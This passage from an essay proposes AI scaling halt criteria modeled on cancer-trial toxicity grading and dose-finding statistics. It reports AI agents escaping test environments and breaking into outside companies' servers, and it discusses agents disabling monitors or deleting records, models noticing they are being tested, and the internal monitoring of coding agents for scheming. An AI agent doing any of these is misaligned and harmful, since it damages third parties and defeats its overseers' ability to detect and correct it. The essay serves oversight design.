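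In *Variation in the Assessment of Immune-Related Adverse Event Occurrence, Grade, and Timing*, Hsiehchen, Watters and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern among patients on immunotherapy, which can make the immune system attack almost any organ. Two experienced oncologists reviewed the records of 52 patients. They largely agreed about which patients had developed an underactive thyroid, a condition with a clear blood test, but disagreed substantially about the other seven harms. Agreement was 80 percent at grades 3 and 4, compared with 61 percent at grade 1 and 59 percent at grade 2. This slightly supports drawing the line at grade 3, although the study included few severe cases. In another study of immunotherapy, *Phenotyping Hepatic Immune-Related Adverse Events*, two clinicians agreed on the type of harm in 18 of 19 cases but on its grade in only nine.

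A longer scale doesn't seem to help. The National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting* traces the system to 1982. In *Interrater Reliability in Toxicity Identification*, Fairchild, Tanksley and colleagues (2020) counted 49 terms in its first version and 837 in its fifth. For their study, two doctors read 100 short clinical notes and listed the symptoms in each. Their lists differed for 93 of the notes, before anyone had graded the symptoms. Some of the terms overlap, so one doctor may write "proctitis" where another writes "rectal hemorrhage".

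The latest version has a different flaw, which matters more for AI. ecancer's *Dermatologists and oncologists call for overhaul of widely used cancer side-effect grading* (2026) reports a complaint from physicians at Mount Sinai in New York that the CTCAE often grades skin reactions by the treatment a patient gets. The same rash can therefore get two different grades if one doctor treats it with a cream and another with pills. The AI equivalent would be to grade an incident by whether the developer shut the model down over it, so a developer that took no action would have no serious incidents.

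### Designs that keep the grades

*Dose-finding designs using a novel quasi-continuous endpoint for multiple toxicities* (Ezzalfani, Zohar and colleagues, 2013) replaces the yes-or-no DLT with a score that also counts milder harms. Each kind of harm at each grade gets a weight that reflects its clinical importance. A patient's total toxicity profile is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a patient with two harms weighted 0.6 and 0.8 scores 1.0 rather than the 1.4 that addition would give.

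Mu, Hu and colleagues (2021) describe several similar scores in *An adaptive gBOIN design with shrinkage boundaries for phase I dose-finding trials*. One, the total toxicity burden, also combines weights for the kinds and grades of harm into one number. Another, the equivalent toxicity score, expresses each grade as a fraction or multiple of a DLT.

The choice can change which group looks worse. Suppose all three patients in Group A have grade 2 harms, while in Group B two patients have no harm and the third has a grade 3. Under the 3+3 design, Group A has no DLTs, so the next patients get a higher dose. Group B has one DLT, so three more patients get the same dose. But if a grade 2 scores 0.5, a grade 3 scores 1 and a grade 4 scores 1.5, Group A totals 1.5 and Group B totals 1.0, which makes Group A worse by this measure.

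The decision can change along with the ranking. In the family of designs that Mu and colleagues extend, investigators compare the average score with two boundaries. They raise the dose if the average is at or below the lower boundary, reduce it if the average is at or above the upper one, and otherwise stay where they are. Dividing each score by 1.5 keeps it between 0 and 1, which gives Group A an average of 0.33 and Group B an average of 0.22. Suppose the investigators are aiming for 0.30, consider 0.18 low enough to justify a higher dose, and consider 0.42 too toxic. If they treat these three possibilities as equally likely, the boundaries that minimize the chance of a wrong decision are:

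lower = log(0.82 ÷ 0.70) ÷ log[(0.30 × 0.82) ÷ (0.70 × 0.18)] ≈ 0.24

upper = log(0.70 ÷ 0.58) ÷ log[(0.42 × 0.70) ÷ (0.58 × 0.30)] ≈ 0.36

Group A falls between the boundaries and stays at its dose, while Group B falls below the lower boundary and moves up. The 3+3 design gave the opposite result for both groups.

Whether the score is right depends on the drug. *phase1RMD*, a paper on software for such trials, points out that patients take many targeted drugs and immunotherapies until their disease gets worse, so mild harms can recur or last for months. *Health-related quality of life as an endpoint in oncology phase I trials* criticizes the usual DLT for leaving out long-lasting moderate harms, which can spoil a patient's life. For a drug like that, three grade 2 harms out of three may well be the worse result. But the answer also depends on the 0.5. If a grade 2 scored 0.25, Group A would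 total 0.75 and look safer than Group B, and no one can determine from the patients' blood which number is correct.

Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024), in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, propose a compromise that keeps the DLT but also uses grade 2 harms to set the size of the next dose increase. The dose rises by less if a patient's worst harm is grade 2 than if it is grade 1.

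### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

AI developers have also tried to set thresholds, mostly for capabilities, where they have no agreed grades and much poorer measurements. Anthropic described its experience when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had hoped to recognize when a model crossed a capability threshold, put stricter safeguards in place itself, and then use its evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. In practice, some models clearly came close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it.

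Its example is biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biological knowledge tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model poses a low risk. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either, since a model that answers questions well may still be of limited use to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". To get better evidence, it supported an extensive wet-lab trial (one involving real laboratory work). The results were still ambiguous, in large part because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

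Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. But it concedes that a company unsure of its own findings has a weak case for asking a whole industry to act on them, and lists this among its reasons for rewriting the policy.

Moving the threshold would not have solved the problem. Anthropic's quick tests can largely rule out a serious risk when a model scores low, but they can't do much to distinguish a mild risk from a dangerous one once a model scores near the top. The laboratory trial was supposed to make that distinction, but by the time it produced a result, the model had changed.

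This is a good reason to set the threshold on a scale of events where possible. Investigators may struggle to reconstruct what an agent did on another company's server, but there is a correct answer, and it doesn't change when a stronger model comes out. Capability tests are a poor basis for a yes-or-no decision to halt until they can show high risk as well as rule it out.

### Severity scales for AI incidents

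No severity scale for AI incidents yet has anything like the standing of the CTCAE. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for an agreed definition of losing control of an AI system in writing about AI, defense, aviation and nuclear power, and found none that policymakers could use. It proposes three degrees of its own, called Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control. Definitions also vary at the mild end. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites OECD work which found that databases and regulations differ on whether a near miss is an incident and whether someone must have been harmed.

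Some scales start too high to serve as a halting criterion. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) sorts containment measures by the severity of the incident they respond to. Its Class 2 measures include emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure across a wide area, with consequences that the paper itself calls nearly certain to be catastrophic. Even the milder classes can cover incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly. Governments may need such a scale, but a halting criterion should stop the developer long before such shutdowns are considered.

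A scale can also be so coarse at the low end that it barely distinguishes one incident from another. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted self-driving car incidents by severity. Analysts had rated 96 percent of the incidents "Negligible" or "Minor" and only three "Substantial", so the weights made little difference. The number of incidents had leveled off, while the weighted total may still have been rising, though the statistical evidence for this was weak (p = 0.078). If the rise is real, incidents are getting worse without getting more frequent, which a plain count would miss. The proposed remedy is a validated scale like those for ordinary road crashes, which separate deaths, disabling injuries, lesser injuries and property damage.

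OpenAI already grades its own agents' behavior. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on a system that had monitored tens of millions of the company's internal coding sessions over five months. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. A rule to halt at the highest level would never have triggered in those five months, while a rule to halt one level lower, at moderate, might have triggered several times a day. Neither rule would have been much use. A workable threshold would have to fall within the moderate level, which the published scale doesn't subdivide.

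Grading of this kind also relies on the developer's own judgment. In July, OpenAI replayed some situations in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. That judgment may well be right, but OpenAI was grading the failures of its own safeguards.

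Grades are more convincing for comparing one model with another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks that staff had given to the company's coding agent. Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, which is useful evidence of improvement, even if Astra may sometimes have detected that it was being tested. But the comparison would be a bad basis for a halting line. When doctors judge a harm against a baseline, they use the patient's condition before the drug, whereas the baseline here would be the developer's previous model, so the worse that model behaved, the more misbehavior the line would permit in its successor.

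### A line or a running score

Should a halting criterion for AI use a line, then, or a score that adds up events of every grade?

The case for a score is stronger in AI than in most drug trials. Serious events are rare and mild ones are plentiful, so a developer that counts only serious events will learn very little for long stretches. Mild events may also reveal a trend. If agents probed the edges of their test environments 10 times last month and 200 times this month on a similar workload, something has probably changed, even if the controls stopped every attempt.

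Somebody has to choose the weights, which is harder for AI agents than for drugs. Clinicians who have treated hundreds of patients can say roughly how many bouts of moderate diarrhea are as bad as one severe bout, but no one has comparable experience with AI agents. A manager who wanted to continue could reasonably argue that blocked attempts deserve a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2. If the total included enough mild events, that change would determine whether it counted as a dose-limiting toxicity.

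Studies of graders show that people still disagree after a threshold is set, but they only need to argue about events near it. If a hospital intrusion and a stolen password are both over the threshold, nobody needs to settle whether the intrusion is twice or ten times as bad. However, mistakes near the threshold have larger consequences. Misjudging an event by one grade shifts a running score by half a point, whereas the same mistake at the threshold can cause or prevent a halt.

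A yes-or-no line is better for deciding whether to halt. People inside the company will look for reasons not to count a particular event, and a rule with many adjustable numbers gives them many. The developer could still use milder events to set the size of the next step, an idea borrowed from Tighiouart and Rogatko. After a run of mild events, the next model might get twice the computing power of the last one instead of four times. Disputes about how to weight these events would then affect how fast the developer scales, which is much easier to compromise on than whether it stops.

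### Five grades for the draft criterion

The draft criterion already lists unauthorized access by an AI agent. It can now grade it:

> The developer grades each case in which an AI agent gains or tries to gain unauthorized access to a computer system outside its assigned environment. A case is grade 1 if a control blocked the attempt, grade 2 if the agent gained access but did not use it, grade 3 if the agent used the access or entered a third party's system, grade 4 if the agent did serious damage or disabled oversight, and grade 5 if irreversible large-scale harm followed. Cases of grade 3 or higher count toward a halt.

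The grades describe what the agent did and what resulted, not how the developer reacted, so a company can't lower a grade by reacting less strongly. They also leave out the agent's intentions. Grade 1 exists so that developers record near misses.

The boundary between grades 2 and 3 has to be the sharpest, because the halt depends on it. An agent uses its access, which makes the event grade 3, if it reads, copies, changes or runs anything on the system. If it only logs in and leaves, the event is grade 2. Any entry into someone else's system is grade 3, because the developer usually can't search the owner's records to establish that its agent touched nothing, and the owner never agreed to the risk.

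The wording of the top grades is much vaguer, and graders tend to disagree about phrases like "serious damage" and "large-scale harm". For grade 5, a developer could borrow the definition of severe harm in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That would leave a very wide range for grade 4, from a wrecked database to dozens of deaths. But disagreement over whether an event is grade 4 or grade 5 doesn't change the yes-or-no result, because both grades count. Disabling oversight is grade 4 even when nothing else happens, because an agent that switches off its monitor or deletes the record of its visit has destroyed the evidence needed for grading.

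The agent that opened one harmless file on a neighboring test server falls in grade 3, which some engineers will find absurd, and they may ask for exemptions like the ones in cancer trials. It would be a mistake to exempt any intrusion that ends within a few minutes. A blood count that recovers in three days shows that the patient's body can cope with the dose, but an agent that leaves a server after three minutes may already have finished, since copying a file of passwords takes seconds. An exemption for systems that hold nothing of value is easier to defend, provided that the developer lists those systems before the run, so that nobody can declare a server worthless after an agent has broken into it.

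## Judging what caused an event and how many events are enough

A grade 3 event is evidence about a model only if the model caused it. Doctors in drug trials likewise have to decide whether the drug caused each harm they record, because seriously ill people can get worse for many other reasons.

### How doctors decide that a drug did it

The doctor who treats the patient usually rates the link between the drug and the harm on a scale from unrelated to definitely related. *Protocol for a randomized, double blind, placebo controlled, crossover trial of Melatonin*, the plan for a trial in people with multiple sclerosis, has typical wording. A link is "unlikely" if, for example, the harm began too long after the dose and something else reasonably explains it. It is "possible" if the timing fits, even though the patient's illness or other medicines may have contributed. "Probable" means such influences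 are unlikely, and "definitely" means the doctor can rule them out.

A DLT is a yes-or-no judgment, so the protocol has to set a threshold on this scale, and many protocols set it low. *First-in-human phase I study of SOR-C13, a TRPV6 calcium channel inhibitor*, a trial in patients with advanced tumors, at first counted anything "possibly, probably or definitely related". Doctors can rarely rule out the cancer itself as the cause in such patients, so requiring "probable" would excuse much of the harm a drug does. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If doctors wrongly blame the drug, later patients may get a dose too low to help them, but if doctors wrongly excuse it, later patients get more of a drug that has already injured somebody.

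A protocol can instead list the causes that stop a harm from counting as dose-limiting. In *A novel approach to reverse Warburg metabolism in patients with recurrent glioblastoma*, a brain cancer trial, a severe harm was dose-limiting if doctors judged it unrelated to the cancer's progression, to another illness or to other medicines. Under such a rule, a severe harm that nobody can explain should count as dose-limiting.

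There is decent evidence that "possibly" is the right place for the cut. Eaton, Iasonos and colleagues (2016), in *Toxicity attribution in phase I trials*, examined 11,909 toxicities in 1,156 patients from 38 trials. Harms that a drug really causes should become more frequent as the dose rises, and harms with other causes should not. The harms that doctors had called even "possibly" related did rise with the dose, while those they had called unlikely or unrelated showed no clear rise. If doctors had been excusing many true drug harms, the excused harms would have risen too. (Phase I doctors normally know the dose, however, and may be quicker to blame a drug when the dose is high.)

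Doctors often blame drugs for problems the drugs didn't cause. In two cancer trials, one of carboxyamino-triazole for lung cancer and one of imatinib after surgery for a digestive tract tumor, 398 patients on placebo had 7,736 adverse events. Doctors attributed 47 percent of them in the first trial and 50 percent in the second to the study drug, which these patients weren't taking. When the same patient had the same problem at several visits, doctors changed their minds about the cause at least once in about a third of cases.

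Severe events happen on placebo too. Chacón, Enrico and colleagues (*Incidence of Placebo Adverse Events in Randomized Clinical Trials*, 2018) pooled ten large trials of cancer drugs given after the main treatment and found an 18 percent incidence of grade 3 or 4 events in the placebo groups. The figure for a single treatment cycle would be lower, but not zero.

Blaming a drug for unrelated harms can badly mislead a small trial. *The impact of non-drug-related toxicities* (Iasonos, Gounder and colleagues, 2012) simulated trials in which doctors mistook 15 percent of unrelated harms for DLTs. The 3+3 design then came within two dose levels of the true maximum tolerated dose only 17 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the continual reassessment method, which re-estimates the risk at every dose from all the patients so far. The 3+3 became more accurate when doctors wrongly excused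 30 percent of the real DLTs, probably because the design tends to stop too early and excusing some harms moves it back toward the right dose.

### The fialuridine deaths

Doctors can also wrongly blame something else when a drug is killing people. In June 1993, one of 15 patients in a US National Institutes of Health trial of fialuridine, a promising hepatitis B drug, was hospitalized with liver failure after about 13 weeks in the trial. The investigators told all the patients to stop taking the drug, but six more developed severe toxicity over the following weeks. Five of the seven died, and liver transplants probably saved the other two, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995).

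An FDA task force reviewed three of the earlier trials of fialuridine and a closely related compound that the body turns into it, and found ten events that suggested liver or pancreas damage. The investigators had attributed none of them to the drug. Many of the patients had HIV as well as hepatitis B and were taking several medicines, so there was nearly always another explanation. The investigators blamed one man's death from an inflamed pancreas on ddI, an HIV drug known to cause that condition, and another man's death from liver failure on his viral infections.

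A 59-year-old man, whom the review calls patient 4D, finished four weeks of fialuridine in September 1992. Surgeons removed his gallbladder in November, his condition deteriorated, and he died in January with lactic acid building up in his blood. The investigators attributed his death to complications of the surgery because he had been off the drug for months and had declined after the operation. The Institute of Medicine later concluded that he died of fialuridine syndrome, but it didn't strongly criticize the investigators because nobody had yet described the syndrome.

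The investigators also took a rise in liver enzymes, normally a warning, as a sign of success, because enzymes often rise for a while when a patient's body clears hepatitis B. The Institute of Medicine recounts that the investigators left enzyme levels out of the 1993 trial's rules for cutting the dose after intense discussion with the manufacturer and the FDA. That was probably not the fatal mistake, because the patients who died had barely raised enzymes even as their livers failed. The Institute of Medicine argues that stopping the earlier trials over enzymes would have rested on a wrong inference. That is true, but stopping them would still have kept those patients off the drug.

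The task force wanted future investigators to assume that the drug caused every harm that occurs during treatment or in the six months afterward. The Institute of Medicine strongly disagreed, pointing out that most approved medicines for serious diseases would do very badly by that standard because the diseases themselves keep injuring people. It still thought that illness or other medicines better explained three of the earlier deaths. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued by contrast that the early trials had shown clear toxicity and should have ended the research.

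The task force also noticed that the investigators seemed to have considered each event separately. Adding the events up might not have revealed the danger in time. The Institute of Medicine tested a version of this idea by comparing the actual number of deaths with an estimate of how many the patients' diseases alone would have caused. Only the last trial had convincingly more deaths than expected, and all of them came after the investigators had stopped it. Even so, the Institute wanted sponsors to report events cumulatively and protocols to state in advance how to tell a drug's effects from the disease's.

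The investigators' unresolved suspicion about patient 4D's death did some good. They had discussed his case with the FDA, described his death in the new protocol and told each participant about it. The Institute of Medicine notes that they therefore recognized the pattern in June 1993 and ended the trial within 12 hours. They were still too late for the other six, partly because the first ten patients had enrolled within about a month, without the usual wait to see how the first few fared.

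Incident investigators at an AI company can adopt this habit with little effort. When they excuse an event, they can keep it on file with the reason. A misconfigured server may well explain one escape, but that explanation is weaker by the fourth, so they can reopen the event if something similar happens.

### Rival causes of an AI event

Suppose an agent working on a coding test gets into another company's server. The cause may be the model's own tendencies, its instructions, the software around the model, a faulty test environment, or a test built to provoke this behavior. Often several contribute. Developers will disagree about which causes should excuse the event, since each requires a different fix and only the model's own tendencies clearly count against it.

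Instructions should excuse an event only if they came from someone entitled to give them, such as a company that asks an agent to test the company's own defenses. If a customer asks an agent to break into a competitor's server, the event should still count, because the customer had no right to authorize it. The developer is deciding whether to build a more capable model, which would be a better tool for the same customer, so the event matters even though the developer could reasonably argue that the customer committed the crime and the model was merely a tool. For the same reason, an event should count when an outsider causes it by tricking the agent with text hidden on a web page.

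Software around the model passes it information, carries out its commands and sometimes runs commands of its own. If a scheduling script connected to the wrong machine and the model never issued the command, the model didn't cause the event. Reviewers can usually establish this from records. If the script only gave the model a password it shouldn't have had, and the model used it, the event still counts as caused by the model.

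Events involving a faulty environment are the hardest to judge, and a faulty environment is probably the most common excuse. If an agent leaves its environment through a security gap that the company left open, the company should close the gap, but the event is still useful evidence about the model. The gap doesn't explain why the agent left, and a stronger model will also find gaps that the engineers don't know about. An engineer who blames the gap is therefore partly right, but wrong to argue that nobody learns anything about the model by halting its successor.

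The engineer has a better argument when the environment misleads the agent. For example, a typing error in the test instructions might replace a practice server's address with one that belongs to a real company, and the agent connects to it and starts work. This seems to reveal little about the model, and a fair-minded investigator would want to excuse the event. But many escapes can be described this way afterward. If a badly labeled network counts as misleading, the excuse will cover most of the events the rule is supposed to catch.

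Events in tests built to provoke misbehavior are easier to judge. A tester can build a fake outside world, with fake companies and passwords, and list it as part of the assigned environment. An agent that breaks into a fake bank is then still inside its environment, so the tester can learn from the break-in without triggering a halt. If the agent gets past the fake bank to a real one, the event counts. It counts even if the developer had switched off safeguards for the test. The model may have behaved worse than the public version would, but thieves and careless customers can remove safeguards too. A harmless motive doesn't excuse an event either, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

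Unlike doctors, AI investigators can repeat the event. They can put the new model and its predecessor in the same faulty environment 200 times each. If the new model leaves 40 times and the old one never does, the model caused the difference, much as a drug causes the difference between a drug group and a placebo group. But a model may detect that the replay is a test, and if both models leave equally often, the result doesn't rule out a problem with the new one, because both may have the same bad tendency. Replays are therefore better for deciding what to fix than for deciding whether an event counts.

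### What three or six patients can show

Even with a perfect judgment of cause, a trial can get the number wrong. The 3+3 design raises the dose after no DLTs in three patients or one in six. Let p be the true probability that a patient has a DLT at this dose. The chance that three patients all avoid one is (1 − p)³. The chance that exactly one of the first three has one is 3p(1 − p)², and the chance that the next three avoid it is again (1 − p)³. The chance of moving up is therefore

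(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

A fairly safe dose that harms 10 percent of patients (p = 0.1) passes 91 percent of the time. A dose that harms 30 percent, close to the usual limit, passes 49 percent of the time, and one that harms half of patients still passes 17 percent of the time.

Small groups also cause trials to stop when they should continue. Suppose a drug is harmless, but each patient has a 10 percent chance of an unrelated severe harm that doctors will blame on it. The trial then has a 91 percent chance of passing each dose, but only a 55 percent chance of passing six in a row.

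A better formula would have limited benefit. In the simulations that Paoletti and colleagues review, every method usually found the correct dose less than 60 percent of the time, and they attribute this more to the small number of patients and the crudeness of the DLT than to the design. The 3+3 works despite its weakness partly because it takes many steps. A dose that has a 50 percent chance of causing a DLT in each patient may pass once, but if the next dose is just as toxic, the chance of both passing is only 3 percent. AI developers who scale up in a few large jumps have fewer chances to catch a problem they missed.

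### Why copies of a model are not separate patients

AI developers can quickly run a model thousands of times, but the true rate of escapes could still be above zero even if none occur. The rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on that rate. If each independent run has probability p of an escape, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large. So if 10,000 runs produce no escapes, the rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence.

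If the model is in wide use and runs a million times a day, an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 would mean up to 300 escapes a day. The developer would need about three million clean runs to bring that limit down to one escape a day.

The runs would also have to be independent, and they generally aren't. Patients differ in their genes, organs and medical histories, so each one shows how the drug affects a somewhat different body. Copies of a model have the same weights, and their runs differ in the task, what the agent encounters, and randomness in the model's output. If a developer repeats 100 tasks 100 times each, it has 10,000 runs but only 100 different situations.

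Survey statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats per task and r measures how alike the repeats are. The value of r is 0 if repeats are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if they always turn out the same way. With 100 repeats and an invented r of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 198 independent ones. This raises the upper limit from 0.03 percent to about 1.5 percent, or up to 15,000 escapes a day at a million runs a day.

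The correction doesn't account for how agents interact or how real users behave. Agents that can exchange files or messages may share a method of escape, so one escape can lead to a hundred more. Real users also bring tasks that testers didn't think of, and a person who finds a prompt that makes the agent misbehave can use it repeatedly.

Shared weights make clean runs less informative than they look, but they make a bad run more informative, because evaluators can't attribute it to an unusually frail copy. The situation may have been unusual, but widespread use produces unusual situations every day, so this is a much weaker reason to discount the failure than a patient's liver disease would be in a drug trial.

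### One serious event or a rate of mild ones

The draft criterion can now say what excuses an event and how many are enough:

An event counts, even if the environment was faulty, unless records show that software other than the model issued the command. Scaling halts after one event of grade 3 or higher, or when the rate of grade 2 events exceeds a limit that the developer set before the runs began.

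The clause leaves the burden of proof with the developer, as "possibly related" does in a drug trial. If the records are missing, the event counts. The event in which an agent followed a mistyped address also counts. That is unfair to the model, but the developer, unlike the affected company, can prevent this kind of false alarm by checking its addresses.

The main drawback of halting after one event would be false alarms. Suppose a developer has a million agent runs a day, or 30 million a month, and a mistyped address or something equally uninformative about the model causes a grade 3 event once in 100 million runs. The developer should expect 0.3 false alarms a month, or 3.6 in an average year, and has a 26 percent chance of at least one in any month. If each halt lasts a week while investigators work out what happened, the developer loses nearly four weeks of scaling a year to false alarms.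 To get the monthly chance below 5 percent, it would have to cut such events to about one in 600 million runs.

Requiring two events in the same month would reduce the chance of a false halt from 26 percent to just under 4 percent, assuming the events are independent. A developer with well-kept test environments might think it deserves this more lenient rule. But the rule would let a dangerous model enter a second system before anyone has to stop, and if the events are rare, the second may come months later and fall outside the window. The week's delay from a false halt is expensive but recoverable, and it falls on the company that chose to run the agents. One event seems the better threshold for grade 3, at least until developers can show from their own records how many of their alarms are false.

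The same threshold would be far too strict for grade 2, in which an agent gains access but doesn't use it. The trial of SOR-C13 at first counted a single grade 2 harm as dose-limiting. After the first two groups of patients, regulators let the investigators drop every grade 2 harm except low blood calcium, which was presumably kept because the drug blocks a calcium channel.

Developers can judge grade 2 events by their rate instead, as some trial designs do for DLTs. Software guidance from MD Anderson, a cancer center in Texas, recommends dropping a dose when there is more than a 95 percent probability that its true toxicity rate exceeds the target. Suppose an AI developer adopts this rule with a limit of one grade 2 event per 100,000 runs, then completes a million runs. A model exactly at the limit would average 10 events. If the developer treated all rates as equally likely beforehand,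 the probability that the true rate is over the limit would pass 95 percent at 15 events, so the developer would stop scaling if it saw 15 or more.

At 14 events the developer could continue, although the probability that the model is over the limit would be about 92 percent. Trial designers can defend such a high cutoff because dropping a useful dose hurts patients. AI developers have less reason to accept one, and with a cutoff of 50 percent they would halt at 10 events. Whichever cutoff they choose, they should count repeats of one task as a single run, and multiple events in those repeats as a single event. Otherwise a developer could lower its event rate by running an easy task another million times.

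## Events discovered after the model has moved on

A developer can count only the events it knows about. In drug trials, and even more so in AI, people discover many events only after making the decisions those events should have informed. By then, other patients may be taking a higher dose, or the developer may have built two more models.

### Harms after the first cycle

Most cancer trials count a harm as dose-limiting only if it occurs in the first treatment cycle. This made sense for older chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give for a limited time, but patients often take targeted drugs for much longer, so harm has more time to develop. *Redefining Dose-Limiting Toxicity* (Postel-Vinay, 2015) describes a review of 445 patients in 36 trials of targeted drugs at one hospital in London and one in France. More than half of the severe toxicities occurred after the first cycle, and more than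 half of the patients had their worst toxicity after it. Under the usual definition, none of these late harms could count as dose-limiting.

Later European data confirmed the pattern. *Towards new methods for the determination of dose limiting toxicities* (Postel-Vinay, Collette, Paoletti et al., 2014) covers the first six cycles of treatment for 2,084 patients in 54 trials. It reports 936 toxicities of grade 3 or higher in the first cycle and 1,087 afterward. In 18.6 percent of patients, the first severe toxicity came after the first cycle, so a doctor who watched only that cycle would have thought these patients were tolerating the drug.

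The first cycle is still the best one to watch, since investigators who stop there see 46 percent of the severe toxicities in a sixth of the time. The later toxicities were spread over as many as five cycles, or about 217 per cycle, less than a quarter of the number in the first. Part of the drop must be due to patients leaving the trials or taking lower doses, so later cycles aren't necessarily that much safer for the patients who remain.

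Ratain (2014), in *Redefining the primary objective of phase I oncology trials*, accepted the European analysis but thought it overlooked how hard it is to tell a drug's effects from the disease's. Telling them apart presumably gets harder in later cycles, as the cancer progresses. Ratain would leave the final choice of dose to a later randomized trial that compares several doses.

The European task force didn't want a longer assessment period either, because it would make trials slower and more expensive and delay patients' access to effective drugs. According to Postel-Vinay, it recommended that investigators keep using the first cycle to time each dose increase, but also consider any late harms that have appeared at lower doses. If a patient on 20 milligrams falls ill in the third month, when other patients are already taking 50, the investigators can consider that illness before giving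 anyone 70.

### Counting half an observation

Statisticians can also use patients whose assessment period hasn't finished. The time-to-event version of the continual reassessment method, the design that re-estimates the risk at every dose as results come in, gives each unharmed patient a weight of

w = t ÷ T

where t is how long investigators have watched the patient and T is the full assessment period. A patient watched for 14 of 28 days without harm counts as half an observation. Patients who have had a DLT count in full, however early it came.

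*Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* (Ameyor, Kubuafor and Baidoo, 2026) shows how the weight w enters the calculation. Let p be the probability of a DLT at a given dose. Each patient without a DLT contributes a factor of (1 − p) raised to the power w to the likelihood. If p is 0.3, the factor is 0.70 for a patient who finishes the observation period and about 0.84 for one who is halfway through, so the second patient is weaker evidence against a high risk. With a 28-day period, three patients without a DLT who have been watched for 28, 14 and 7 days count as 1.75 observations, and the trial can keep enrolling while the investigators wait for the rest.

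This weighting assumes that harm is equally likely on every day of the period. If the daily risk instead starts at zero and rises steadily, only about a quarter of the harms will appear in the first half, so 14 days without harm should count as roughly a quarter of an observation. A design that counts them as half will tend to raise the dose too quickly.

Ameyor and colleagues replace the fixed weight with one that they re-estimate during the trial from the times at which harms have occurred so far. They simulated trials of 30 patients with a 12-week assessment period. With the adaptive weights, 20.2 percent of patients got a dose above the true maximum tolerated dose, compared with 34.0 percent under the fixed weights, and the two designs identified the correct dose about equally often. The real improvement may well be smaller, because the simulated harms followed the same kind of curve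 that the method assumes. Also, the formulas as printed give no weight to a patient who completes the period unharmed, which would discard the best evidence that a dose is safe and make any design more cautious.

### Late onset and late detection

An AI developer could use the same time-based weights, but elapsed time is often the wrong thing to measure. A drug's late harm usually hasn't happened yet when doctors examine the patient, so a more careful examination wouldn't find it. An AI event may have happened months ago and been recorded in logs that nobody has read, in which case waiting another month won't reveal it unless someone reads them.

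The distinction isn't perfect. The fialuridine investigators misjudged harms that were already in their patients' records, and an AI model may first misbehave when a customer gives it a kind of task that nobody has tried before. But late detection is probably the larger problem in AI, and it is easier to fix because developers decide how much of their logs to read.

For unread logs, the share of events that a review would find takes the place of t ÷ T. If a review finds 60 percent of events and turns up six, the estimated total is about ten (6 ÷ 0.6), which leaves about four undiscovered. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be 8 or 13.

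To estimate the 60 percent, a developer can have two teams search the same logs independently. Suppose Team A finds six events, Team B finds five, and three are on both lists. Team A found three of Team B's five, or 60 percent, so it probably found about 60 percent of all the events, which puts the total at about ten. The teams found eight different events between them, so both probably missed about two. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate of missed events will be too low if some events are hard for anyone to spot, or if both teams overlook the same ones, which is likely when they use the same AI model to read the logs.

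Correcting for undiscovered events can change the decision to halt. The developer with a limit of one grade 2 event per 100,000 runs had to halt at 15 events in a million runs, but that threshold assumes it found every event. If it finds only 60 percent, a model exactly at the limit would produce 6 known events on average instead of 10, and the same 95 percent rule would require a halt at 10 known events. At grade 3, where a single event is enough to require a halt, a review that finds 60 percent of events has a 40 percent chance of clearing a model that had exactly one.

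### What developers found in their old logs

Anthropic began a search of this kind on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It notified the three organizations on July 27, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

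In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, a January break-in at an outside company involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had left out a set of runs that also had internet access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's safety case for Opus 4.6, dates from March, about five months before the discovery. Knowing about the break-in might not have changed METR's assessment, since breaking into an outside company isn't the same as sabotaging Anthropic, but the reviewers would surely have wanted to know.

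Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of how many a search would miss. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

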